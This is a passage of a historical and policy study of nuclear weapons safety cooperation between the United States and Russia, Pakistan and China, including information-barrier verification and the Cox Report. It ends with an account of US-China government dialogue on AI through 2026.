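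Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the sanctions that followed restricted official contact. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration secretly began helping Pakistan guard its arsenal. American press reports in 2007 put the cost at almost $100 million over six years, for helicopters, night-vision goggles, radiation detectors and training. American officials considered offering PALs but decided against it, because they feared that explaining a built-in lock would reveal too much about American weapons and expected the Pakistanis to suspect a hidden "kill switch". Pakistan later said it had developed its own coded controls.

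These concerns fit Ding's theory, because engineers on the two sides had no history of contact that might have eased them. But there was also a legal obstacle, which years of contact would not have removed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only five nuclear weapon states and forbids them to help any other country make nuclear weapons. Government lawyers worried that supplying locks to Pakistan would count as help.

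### The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange

The Russians asked for help. They were bringing warheads back from other republics in unprecedented numbers and taking many of them apart, which according to CISAC is the most dangerous stage of a weapon's life, because by then its explosives have aged, its metal has corroded and its parts have changed shape. Russian scientists also remembered the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, which they blamed on Soviet isolation from foreign experts. At Los Alamos in December 1992, Radi Il'kaev of Sarov proposed unclassified consultations on warhead safety. He later said that the Americans were ahead in technical safety devices, and that Russian specialists wanted to depend less on people following rules.

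Washington was slow to respond, so Sandia started without a formal agreement. Its director had turned down an invitation to join the other laboratory directors in Russia in 1992 because the political risk seemed too high. In 1993 a Sandia vice president, Roger Hagengruber, set up a $1 million account from the weapons budget to pay for contacts. David Nokes, who ran the effort, recalled that a few officials in Washington were willing to approve it and nobody would refuse. By the end of September the American laboratories had 40 small projects under way with the Russians, worth $500,000 in total.

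The two sides then held four symposia, two in each country, on subjects such as risk analysis and hazardous materials. At a planning meeting in Ekaterinburg, a Russian asked Paul White of Los Alamos what to do "when you can no longer count on people" to obey the rules. Rodion Voznyuk of Snezhinsk thought the meetings also reassured Russian security officials, who saw that scientists could talk without breaking the regulations. Formal negotiations began in February 1994 and took only three rounds.

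The laboratories had enough freedom to begin before their government had made up its mind, although the State and Energy Departments had to approve the meetings. A private company, the American disk-drive maker Seagate, had been in contact with VNIIA even earlier. In 1989 the institute's director, Yuri Barmakov, visited Seagate to discuss a joint factory in Ukraine, a plan that ended when the Soviet Union broke up. Seagate could offer to share disk-drive technology because it owned it, but only a government could authorize a conversation about warheads.

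The U.S. and Russian governments' *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994), signed in Moscow on December 16, covered three subjects:

- the safety and security of warheads and their materials during dismantlement
- the protection of warheads and their components "through external means"
- published information about warhead design, and criteria for deciding what to publish

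Under the last of these, two rivals were to help each other keep weapons knowledge away from everyone else.

The agreement allowed the two sides to share only unclassified information, but a government could mark what it sent as sensitive. The recipient then had to limit it to the people who needed it and keep it from third countries. Olga Vorontsova of Sarov said that in practice this created three categories of information: what neither side could share, what only American and Russian specialists could see, and what anyone could have. She counted the procedures for handling the second category among the program's achievements.

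A steering committee drawn from the energy and defense ministries of both countries approved the work by consensus. Each side was to pay its own costs unless they agreed otherwise, and neither could sue the other over damage caused by using the information. The Moscow Protocol, a related 1996 arrangement, added that scientists should avoid direct applications to warheads and that exchanges should benefit both countries, according to slides published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023).

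The participants completed more than 100 projects. One of the best remembered began with a talk by Livermore specialists at Sarov in June 2000. High explosives can stick to the metal parts of an old warhead, and prying them off is dangerous. The Americans explained that they dissolved the explosives with dimethyl sulfoxide, a common industrial solvent. A Russian stood up and said, "you have just given us a gift!" The method was simple enough to pass on in a single talk, so the exchange depended little on tacit knowledge. But without years of contact, the Americans would probably not have been at Sarov or known that the Russians had the same problem.

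Other projects required closer collaboration. VNIIA developed a system called AMIS to monitor the condition of a warhead in its container, and Sandia developed a similar one called T-1. Each tested the other's equipment. The Russian Defense Ministry then let the partners use one of its research centers in Saint Petersburg to test versions of AMIS for storage sites, trucks and trains. The fire departments of Los Alamos and Sarov exchanged visits to discuss wildfires, which later threatened both laboratories. After the attacks of 2001, the partners added more than 36 projects on nuclear terrorism, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*. One Russian safety expert credited the exchanges with new federal regulations on weapons safety and emergency response.

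The agreement assumed that each country would pay its own costs, but Russia usually could not, and American contracts covered much of the work. Vorontsova said this inequality hung over the relationship "like the sword of Damocles". Barmakov admitted that curiosity and money had attracted his institute at first. By the early 2000s, the institute's finances had recovered and it was more interested in the science, but the cooperation was already slowing down.

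### What four cases can prove

The Soviet case rules out the simplest political explanation, that rivals never share safety technology while they are hostile. The other three cases are harder to interpret because they differ in several ways at once. Russia in 1994 was on good terms with the United States and already had an advanced arsenal, so sharing safety methods could hardly spread nuclear weapons to a new country. Pakistan had recently been under sanctions, had no recognized status under the treaty and feared sabotage. The United States might have withheld the locks from Pakistan even if engineers had met as often in Islamabad as in Sarov.

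Contact may also result partly from political will. From the 1970s, American scientists secretly advised France on its nuclear weapons through "negative guidance". The French described what they planned to do, and the Americans indicated whether they were on the right track, which limited what the Americans had to reveal. The two allied governments wanted to cooperate on a complex subject and found a way to do it. Il'kaev likewise attributed the speed of the Russian work partly to approval by both countries' top leaders.

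The order of events in Russia supports Ding's argument. The test measurements of 1988, the design of transport containers in 1992 and the symposia of 1993 each brought the engineers closer to the warhead, and several participants say that each step made the next possible. These participants favored the work, but the negotiating record is consistent with their recollections. The governments settled a formal agreement quickly once the experts had been meeting for a year.

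It is less clear that the United States shared the most complex devices with Russia. The agreement covered protection by external means, and the projects that participants describe concern containers, monitoring, explosives and emergencies rather than the locks inside a warhead. Ding's theory seems most convincing in a modest form, in which regular contact between engineers is probably necessary for sharing complex safety methods but not enough without political approval. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson for AI from the history of PALs, and warns against advancing a rival's capabilities in the process.

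### When and why the exchange ended

Ding's Russian case runs until 2007, but the agreement expired in 2005. It took effect on June 1, 1995, for five years, and the two countries could extend it only in writing, five years at a time. Hathaway's *Executive Agreements Database, Statement Regarding the Protocol with Russia* records one extension, signed in Moscow on June 3, 2000, and effective that day. Arms Control Today's *Plutonium, Early-Warning Accords Advanced at U.S.-Russian Summit* confirms that it was for five years.

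The U.S. State Department's *Treaties in Force* (2006) lists many agreements with Russia but not this one, and the department's list for November 2007 also omits it. The later date may reflect work that continued after the agreement ended. Jose Saloio of Sandia said there were no new projects by 2006 and that the partners had finished the old ones by 2009.

Participants disagree about why the governments let the program lapse. Several people from Sandia blamed a loss of focus after 2000, when the program received more money and federal supervision, added laboratories, and took on goals such as arms control. Vorontsova, on the Russian side, made a similar complaint. Voznyuk said that projects were moving into more sensitive subjects and that Russian authorities rejected a plan to model dismantlement on computers. In 2003, politicians told his institute not to sign new contracts.

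Both sides tried to revive the agreement. In 2006 the Americans proposed additional documents on intellectual property and liability, which took a lot of time. In 2008 Sergei Kiriyenko, the head of Rosatom, suggested a separate agreement on basic and applied research instead. Vorontsova concluded that the program had exhausted its 1990s purposes but had shown that sensitive cooperation was possible "in the absence of political friendship".

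### Measuring a secret object

Some of the later work concerned how one country could confirm that the other was dismantling real warheads. When the governments renewed the agreement in 2000, they added dismantlement in wording that White called deliberately ambiguous. To confirm that a warhead is real, an inspector has to measure it or its parts, but an ordinary measurement would reveal its design. An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object but displays only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

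The laboratories had faced a simpler version of this problem in 1988, when the cables used to measure a test's yield could also record an electromagnetic pulse that would reveal secret information. Evgeny Avrorin recalled in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies roundtable that the Soviet team at first struggled to explain its concern without giving away the secret. The engineers then filtered out the high-frequency part of the pulse, which was not needed to measure the yield.

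In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative, which was to let the agency's inspectors monitor material from dismantled weapons at sites such as the Mayak storage facility. The inspectors would come from many countries, so neither government could let them see the shape or exact composition of a weapon part. The partners agreed to check "attributes", general properties that a part from a weapon should have. Sarov built a system for this with help from the American laboratories. It checked whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there were more than two kilograms of it.

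To check the grade, the system measures the ratio of two isotopes. Weapons-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, and the test requires less than one gram of plutonium-240 for every ten grams of it. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. A cooled germanium detector beside the container sorts them by energy, and a computer counts those in a plutonium-240 peak at 642 kiloelectronvolts and a plutonium-239 peak at 646. The two energies are so close that the container absorbs almost the same fraction of each. Gram for gram, plutonium-240 emits about 3.05 times as many gamma rays in its peak as plutonium-239 does in the other, so the ratio by mass is

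r = (C₂₄₀ / C₂₃₉) / 3.05

where C is the number of counts in each peak, after the computer has subtracted the background and a nearby signal from americium. Suppose it finds 1,800 counts in the first peak and 10,000 in the second. Then r is 0.059, which is below the limit of 0.1, and a green light comes on. The inspector never sees the counts or the ratio. Russia treats the exact isotopic composition of its weapons plutonium as secret, and the full gamma-ray spectrum could reveal even more.

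The mass test also uses this hidden result. A neutron counter estimates how much plutonium-240 is present, say 140 grams. If r is 0.059, plutonium-240 makes up about 5.6% of the total, so the container holds about 2.5 kilograms of plutonium and passes. A pass does not prove that the plutonium came from a warhead, because a country could put the same amount of weapons-grade metal in a container.

The detectors and computer sit in a shielded enclosure with no network connection. The computer runs a fixed program, keeps its data in memory that is erased when the power goes off, and sends only the state of the lights to the outside. If somebody opens the enclosure during a measurement, a switch cuts the power.

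The host country must be confident that the box does not reveal secret data, for instance through a hidden transmitter. The inspector must be confident that the results are accurate, since a host could program the box to show green for any container. Whichever side builds the box, the other has reason to distrust it. Once the box has measured a secret object, the host also cannot let the inspector take it away for examination, because it might still hold some of the data.

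Engineers can reduce the problem by designing the box together, keeping it simple and testing it on unclassified plutonium samples. The host can also build several copies and let the inspector choose which to use and which to take apart beforehand. If the host has rigged five of ten boxes and the inspector dismantles three at random, there is a 1 in 12 chance that none of the three is rigged. This works only if the inspector can recognize tampering in a dismantled box.

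American laboratories demonstrated an information barrier to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in August 2000, using a real weapon component, and Sarov demonstrated its own system to Americans in 2009. The Trilateral Initiative had ended in 2002, when its partners declared the technical and legal work finished, but the two governments never signed an agreement to put it into practice. White said the governments had never used the joint work on dismantlement either, and that it remained "on the shelf".

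## The American and Chinese weapons laboratories, 1978 to 2006

Physicists with links to China's nuclear weapons program began visiting Los Alamos in 1978, ten years before the test measurements in Nevada and Kazakhstan. The American and Chinese weapons laboratories had just finished their first large joint project when a congressional inquiry into spying ended the exchange in 1999. Attempts to revive it had failed by 2006.

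The fullest history is Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Hecker proposed the joint program to Washington and still thinks it was right. Two earlier accounts help to check his. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) is by Sandia's project manager. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford University critique of the committee's inquiry, includes a chapter by Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist. Prindle and Di Capua also worked in the program, so none of the three writers is neutral.

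### Visitors to Los Alamos and Lop Nur

In July 1978 twelve Chinese scientists touring American laboratories visited Los Alamos. One of them, Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a talk about the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. In the 1960s Yang had belonged to the same research group in Copenhagen as Ray Nix, who by 1978 was a Los Alamos theorist. Yang was also close to the founders of China's nuclear weapons program, though few people even in China knew this until his obituary appeared in 2022.

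Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, had helped to start the American work on PALs. At a banquet in Washington in January 1979, the Chinese physicist K. C. Wang asked Agnew what his interests were. "Defense science," Agnew said, and Wang replied, "Oh, well, that's nice." Agnew did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. Agnew then received an invitation from Yang.

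Agnew left Los Alamos that year to run General Atomics, a private nuclear company. After a first visit to China, he agreed to return only if he could see Lop Nur, the nuclear test site in the northwest. Yang arranged it, and in 1982 Agnew, traveling as a private citizen, became the first Westerner to go there. He walked through the tunnels, talked to the drillers and took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyze.

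Pan reports in the *Foreign Service Journal* that what American visitors learned about the geology and depth of the tunnels later let the United States estimate Chinese yields more precisely. Pan has co-written work with Hecker, but Agnew also said that Los Alamos had wanted the samples for this purpose.

Agnew's hosts asked him for help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That argument was weaker for China than it would later be for Pakistan, because the treaty recognizes China as a nuclear power, although China had not yet joined. Agnew thought the refusal very shortsighted.

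Contact continued through two channels. From 1984, specialists from the civilian China Institute of Atomic Energy trained at American laboratories in nuclear safeguards, the measurements and records that show whether any nuclear material is missing. They later set up accounting systems at China's first two nuclear power plants. Yang handled the military channel. In June 1988 he brought five weapons scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, known as the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb.

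John Hopkins, who led the weapons program at Los Alamos, visited Lop Nur and several weapons institutes in June 1990, a year later than planned because of the Tiananmen Square protests. The Chinese knew that only two of the five people in his party, Hopkins and his wife Adele, a chemist, were weapons scientists and that the other three worked in intelligence. One of those three was Danny Stillman, who later proposed the cleanup at Degelen Mountain. The trip gave Americans some of their best access, but the Cox Report and its Stanford critics both overlook it and date the end of these early contacts to the late 1980s.

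### "No mixing"

In February 1994 Yang brought another group to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. It included General Qian Shaojun, a senior official of COSTIND, the military commission that oversaw weapons research. Hu Side, who was about to head the China Academy of Engineering Physics, also came. The academy designs China's nuclear weapons, mainly at Mianyang in Sichuan province. The visitors asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the American visit to Lop Nur, but the Energy Department refused.

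That May, Yang handed his role over to Hu and faxed Hecker advice that there should be "no mixing" of scientific and official visits. Yang said Hecker could work directly with Hu and the academy if he came as a scientist, but had to go through COSTIND in Beijing if he came as an official.

Hecker found that the advice matched how the academy worked. Its director could approve foreign visits and collaboration with outside scientific institutions and private companies, as long as they complied with Chinese law. He needed approval from higher officials only when foreign officials were involved. Hecker could come as a scientist because he was formally a university employee. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim that contact is easier for state programs, because the academy belonged to the state but could deal more freely with visitors who did not represent a government.

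Hecker and four colleagues went to Mianyang in the first week of October 1994. They found facilities about as primitive as those in Russia, some hidden in the hills because the academy had once feared Soviet bombing. The Chinese scientists talked openly, even about Tiananmen Square. They expected to sign a ban on all nuclear tests and wanted to run a few more first, which they said would make their weapons safer.

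The academy exploded a device at Lop Nur that same week, on October 7, though Hecker did not know it at the time. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, writes in a 2025 history that the test demonstrated key principles for smaller, second-generation warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. China did make a safety improvement in its last tests, but it did not claim success with explosives that resist accidental detonation until July 1996. Hecker's hosts had told him something true about the test program but left out much of its military purpose.

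Even so, the visits raised specific concerns. Hecker's group told Charles Curtis at the Energy Department that China seemed to rely on careful handling, rather than design, to prevent accidents. In particular, Chinese warheads did not appear to be "one-point safe". A one-point safe weapon produces no significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off by accident at any single point. The group's assessment was an informed guess based on conversations.

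### A small program under close supervision

The State Department authorized the joint program in July 1994. Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary, asked the Energy Department to establish contacts between the weapons laboratories, limited at first to arms control and nonproliferation. The directors of the three American laboratories made a formal proposal in January 1995, and the academy accepted it.

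The State Department chaired an interagency group that supervised the work. The Energy and Defense Departments, the arms control agency, the National Security Council and the White House science office also had seats. In 1995 the group approved four subjects:

- MPC&A, the protection and accounting of nuclear material
- atmospheric science related to nonproliferation
- technology for monitoring nuclear materials and processes
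- technical questions about monitoring a test ban

It later added export controls, but most of what the scientists wanted to do was still left out. The academy had listed shock waves, lasers, accelerators and computational physics among its interests. Hecker had recommended starting with basic research, as Los Alamos had in Russia, and including weapons safety. But most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. According to Hecker, Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with China's weapons designers because of the restrictions.

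At its peak the program paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory. Each country covered its own costs, so the Chinese program involved neither the money nor the resentment that came with American aid to Russia.

Di Capua describes elaborate precautions. Counterintelligence staff checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors. The only classified area the visitors could enter was the director's office, where protocol required a welcome. Americans traveling to China brought their own interpreters, stayed together and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. Counterintelligence officers briefed them beforehand and questioned them afterwards, and the American embassy had to approve each trip. The meetings were therefore controlled, though someone could still have revealed sensitive information in conversation.

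The workshops sometimes reached people whom American diplomats could not. In August 1997 specialists from Los Alamos and Sandia explained in Beijing how they helped their government decide which nuclear technology to bar from export. Eighteen scientists traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. At the end, a representative of the academy said that its scientists knew which technologies were critical and that "the government has to listen to us." Prindle reports that the American embassy considered the workshop its only access to the military side of China's nuclear complex.

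In 1996 the Americans also proposed a joint study of seismic waves from mining explosions, to help a future monitoring network distinguish such explosions from nuclear tests. The academy said the work was outside its field. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's tests, feared that the data would let others work out the secret yields of past explosions. The Soviet government had shared the yields of its own past tests in 1988, but in exchange for American data.

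The main project was a model system for protecting nuclear material, similar in purpose to the one at Sarov. It occupied a vault-type room containing real nuclear material at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, about 45 kilometers from Beijing. The Chinese provided the room, the material and the instruments for measuring it. The Americans provided the intrusion sensors, a computer that displayed entries and alarms, and the accounting software. Scientists from the academy and the American laboratories also wrote a guide in English and Chinese. The demonstration of the system probably took place on July 21, 1998, the date Di Capua gives. Hecker dates it to June, but Prindle, writing shortly beforehand, expected it in July.

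Late that year the partners planned to apply one of the techniques at a Chinese nuclear fuel factory. They also expected to start seismic work with the Northwest Institute after all.

### Why the United States withheld the locks

Among the recognized nuclear powers in Ding's cases, the United States withheld complex safety devices only from China. Ding attributes this partly to limited contact between American and Chinese engineers. That explanation fits the kind of contact they had, which was mostly lectures and tours until joint projects began in 1997. It fits the length of the contact less well, because the Chinese visits began sixteen years before Washington agreed to exchange safety methods with Russia, whose weapons scientists had by then worked with Americans for only six years.

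The Chinese expressed interest in weapons safety in 1994, and Hecker supported them. The State Department then kept weapons safety and basic physics out of the program, so the engineers could not build the relationship that Ding considers necessary. Political caution may therefore explain both the limited contact and the refusal. American reluctance may have made little difference to China's weapons, because Hecker's group suspected by 1994 that Russia had already helped China with PALs.

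### The Cox Report

The inquiry that ended the exchange began in June 1998, when the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to find out whether two American companies investigating failed satellite launches had helped China improve its missiles. The committee had six months to finish its work. In mid-October its staff learned that China had obtained design information about the W-88, the warhead on American Trident submarine missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*.

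The information came from a Chinese document that an unsolicited informant had given the CIA in 1995. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant, but analysts still concluded that the document contained American design information.

Arms Control Today's *The Cox Report* records that the committee's five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved the classified report, which they issued on January 3, 1999. On March 6 *The New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced the dismissal of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist there. Prosecutors later charged Lee with copying restricted files to an insecure computer, but never with passing them to China. He spent months in solitary confinement, pleaded guilty to one count and went free with an apology from the judge. The newspaper's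 editors admitted in September 2000 that parts of their coverage had fallen short. Hecker, who had been Lee's director, thinks the plea understated how serious the security violations were.

A declassified version of the report followed on May 25. By then the intelligence agencies had completed their own study. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) gives its main conclusions. Admiral David Jeremiah led a panel of six outside experts that reviewed and endorsed the study and added comments in the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999). (Hecker names different people as the other members, apparently by mistake.) The table compares these findings with those of the committee and the Stanford reviewers.

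| Question | Cox committee | Intelligence agencies and Jeremiah panel | Stanford reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did China steal secrets? | Yes, on every warhead deployed on American ballistic missiles and on the neutron bomb | Yes, classified weapons information | Perhaps, but the published evidence is one document about one system |
| Did they help China? | China will use them in its next generation of warheads | They probably sped up the program, but had not yet changed China's deployed forces | Nothing published traces a Chinese weapon to them, and new designs would need tests |
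| Did scientific visits contribute? | Visits helped China to target American weapons scientists | Contact with scientists was one of several sources, whose shares nobody can determine | There is no evidence that visitors abused their access |
| What should happen to contacts? | The government should assess their risks and benefits | The government should assess them separately and not lose their value | Guard the real secrets closely and keep the exchanges |

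The intelligence study is probably the best guide because its authors saw the classified evidence, although some of them came from the laboratories under suspicion. It supports the committee's central charge of theft but not its most alarming conclusions. It lists contact with foreign scientists among the sources of China's progress, along with publications, press leaks and China's own research, so it does not show that the scientific visits were harmless.

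The Stanford reviewers are most convincing about the quality of the committee's work. Only about 35 of the report's 900 pages deal with nuclear weapons, and those pages contain 13 of its 1,886 references. The committee also wrote that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, although it had deployed three kinds. The reviewers are less able to say what China had stolen, and they acknowledge that some of the committee's evidence may have remained secret. They accept that a separate review under former senator Warren Rudman had found a dismal security record at the Energy Department. Michael May, who edited the Stanford review, was a former director of Livermore.

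The committee conceded that the effect of the thefts was hard to judge "because so much is unknown," according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, called it "a reach" to claim that stolen secrets had given China weapons information equal to America's.

None of the published findings identifies a secret that leaked through the joint program of the 1990s. Earlier contact had been less secure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* describes the case of Peter Lee, a laboratory scientist who reportedly passed laser data to China in 1985, ten years before the interagency group and its precautions. His case shows that the fear of leaks through scientific meetings was reasonable.

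Both the committee and the Jeremiah panel wanted the government to weigh the risks of contact against its benefits. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, one of the Stanford reviewers, complained that the committee had not tried to do this itself (Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*). Hecker says the government, especially Congress, ignored the panel's advice about maintaining contacts.

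The exchange was already ending while they argued. In February 1999 the Northwest Institute told the Americans that the seismic work would have to wait, and the China Institute of Atomic Energy postponed an American visit. Then Sha Zukang, the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, withdrew from a meeting at Sandia, saying that a Chinese official's presence at a weapons laboratory would inflame passions further. China cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for the next few years, and American agencies and members of Congress also strongly discouraged contact.

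Contacts outside the laboratories were much less affected. The American nuclear regulator kept working with its Chinese counterpart on civilian reactors. The weapons academy kept meeting American academics, including John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist who had written a history of the Chinese bomb. In this case, a quarrel between the governments closed the channel between state laboratories but not these others.

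### The letter Washington would not write

By late 2003 relations between Washington and Beijing had improved. Linton Brooks, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, said in a letter that the department was willing to resume cooperation. In January 2004 Hecker stopped in Beijing on the way home from a trip to North Korea with Lewis, and Hu Side told him the letter was not enough. General Qian wanted a senior official to state that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial".

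Brooks tried several times in 2005 and 2006, but he could only get the Bush administration to agree that the cooperation had been legal. Because of what the Cox Report had implied, officials would not accept that it had benefited the United States. Brooks eventually told Hecker that the Chinese would have to get over it.

Hu explained that Qian would not give way because Chinese media had repeated the committee's claims, and many readers believed that the country's famous weapons pioneers owed their success to theft. Even the scientists' relatives and friends seemed to believe it. Hecker heard from Chinese colleagues that the government had tried to repair the damage with a public ceremony and medals. Di Capua describes what appears to be the same event in September 1999, which honored 23 scientists and officially marked the fiftieth anniversary of the People's Republic. The anniversary would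 have been a reason for medals anyway, so the link to the Cox Report depends on what Hecker's colleagues told him.

Some work resumed without the letter, mostly with civilian institutions. In 2005 Los Alamos led another demonstration of material security at the China Institute of Atomic Energy. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive sources. The Chinese participants had instructions not to call any of this work "lab-to-lab".

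The weapons academy took little part. Hu said only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects, and that it was more interested in basic science. He also expected government officials to have a key role in any future cooperation, so the Chinese side had also lost the freedom that Yang had described in 1994.

Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005 and found it easier to work with the academy's scientists from there. Over the following years they held workshops on nuclear terrorism, North Korea's program and tracing the origin of nuclear material. He writes that the workshops resembled what he had first hoped the laboratories would do together. As a private university, Stanford could stay out of the dispute over the letter, but it could not offer access to American weapons facilities or make commitments for the US government.

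The official position did not change. Barack Obama supported laboratory exchanges as a candidate in 2008, but his administration did not write the letter either. In 2014 Hui Zhang called for the exchanges to resume, starting with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Hecker sees little political support for resuming them in 2026.

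### What each side learned

Americans gained an unusually close view of China's secretive nuclear weapons program. According to Pan, Yang arranged for them to visit nearly all of its facilities. They met the designers who were taking over from the founding generation, and learned how China was preparing to maintain its warheads without testing. They could not have learned most of this from satellites and seismometers. It is harder to tell how much this knowledge affected American decisions, since the evidence comes mainly from people who made the visits.

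Hecker says Chinese scientists gained something too. He thinks they cared less about particular weapons than about how American laboratories recruit people, organize research and check computer models against experiments. In 1981 Vice Premier Fang Yi asked Louis Rosen, a Los Alamos physicist, how China could catch up in science. Rosen advised sending hundreds of young researchers abroad every year, for at least a year each. Fang then asked whether Los Alamos would accept some, and Rosen realized this was the main reason he had been invited.

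This knowledge was largely tacit. Security rules could keep visitors from seeing warhead drawings, but they did little to stop someone who worked in a laboratory for a year from learning how it was run. The weapons academy later rebuilt itself on the American model, with large experimental facilities, powerful computers and its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students by the end of 2021. Hecker now considers the academy competitive with the American laboratories in most of the technology for maintaining weapons without testing.

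Contact between the weapons laboratories was probably a small part of this education. Far more Chinese scientists studied at American universities, and the United States described its approach to maintaining warheads in published work. Much of the rebuilding also took place after 1999, so the break did not stop the academy's progress, though Washington could no longer observe it. An earlier break might have slowed China more, but there is no way to test that.

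The academy also worked with Russia's weapons laboratories. Specialists from Snezhinsk traveled to Mianyang in May 1993 to calibrate sensors for high-pressure experiments, a subject much closer to weapons design than anything the Americans later approved. When the academy's president sent medical supplies to Sarov and Snezhinsk in June 2020, he described the cooperation as long and ongoing.

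## Government talks on AI between the United States and China

The American and Chinese weapons laboratories have barely worked together since the Cox Report, but the two governments began official talks on AI in 2024 and revived them in 2026. Officials have done most of the talking, although private companies own most of the systems they discuss.

### Geneva and Lima

President Biden and President Xi agreed to set up government talks on AI at a summit in California on November 15, 2023, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Their officials met once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", China Daily reported, but they published no joint statement.

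The delegations were poorly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an American team of technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials, although the two Americans in charge, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, were policy officials who specialized in technology. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. China's science and industry ministries, its planning commission and its internet regulator took part in a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. These agencies probably brought some technical knowledge to the talks.

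According to Geopolitechs, the two governments also wanted different things from the talks. China treated them as one pillar of a steadier relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States wanted a specialized channel for managing risks. The negotiators of 1987 could more easily decide whom to send because, unlike the delegates to the Geneva meeting on AI, they had a specific quantity to measure, and their weapons laboratories employed the people who could measure it.

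In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The United States had already adopted a similar policy in 2022, so the new element was China's public agreement. The leaders set up no way to verify either country's compliance. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results of the official talks modest.

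The channel then lapsed when Trump returned to office, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the American side had staffed it. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found the team "far more laissez-faire" and not very interested. The staffing helps explain why the channel closed, and the lack of interest helps explain why nobody reopened it for two years.

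### From Beijing to Washington

American officials told the same newspaper that a new AI model, Anthropic's Mythos, changed the administration's mind. The model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026, and they quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May. American media listed three AI topics for that summit: unexpected behavior by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by people outside government. The Wire China noted that neither government had confirmed the list. On May 19, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced the result, an agreement to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

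Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, predicted that the two sides would at most settle basic terms in the first session, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). In early September, Chen (2026) described the session as the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office (*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*).

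Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held that session in New York in September. China's Commerce Ministry said it took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The same round also covered tariff cuts, new boards for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade deal. The AI talks had therefore moved from diplomats and security officials to economic officials. Bessent and He had more authority than the officials who met in Geneva, but they also had many other matters to settle.

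Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) reported that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. Each government then published its own summary. The table compares the wording of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) with that of the Chinese State Council's text, both as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

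| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

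The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept the ordinary term for AI. The administration uses the new term for all AI, so both terms are meant to cover the same thing, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people, which nobody has yet built. An official who read the American text that way could conclude that almost nothing needs reporting.

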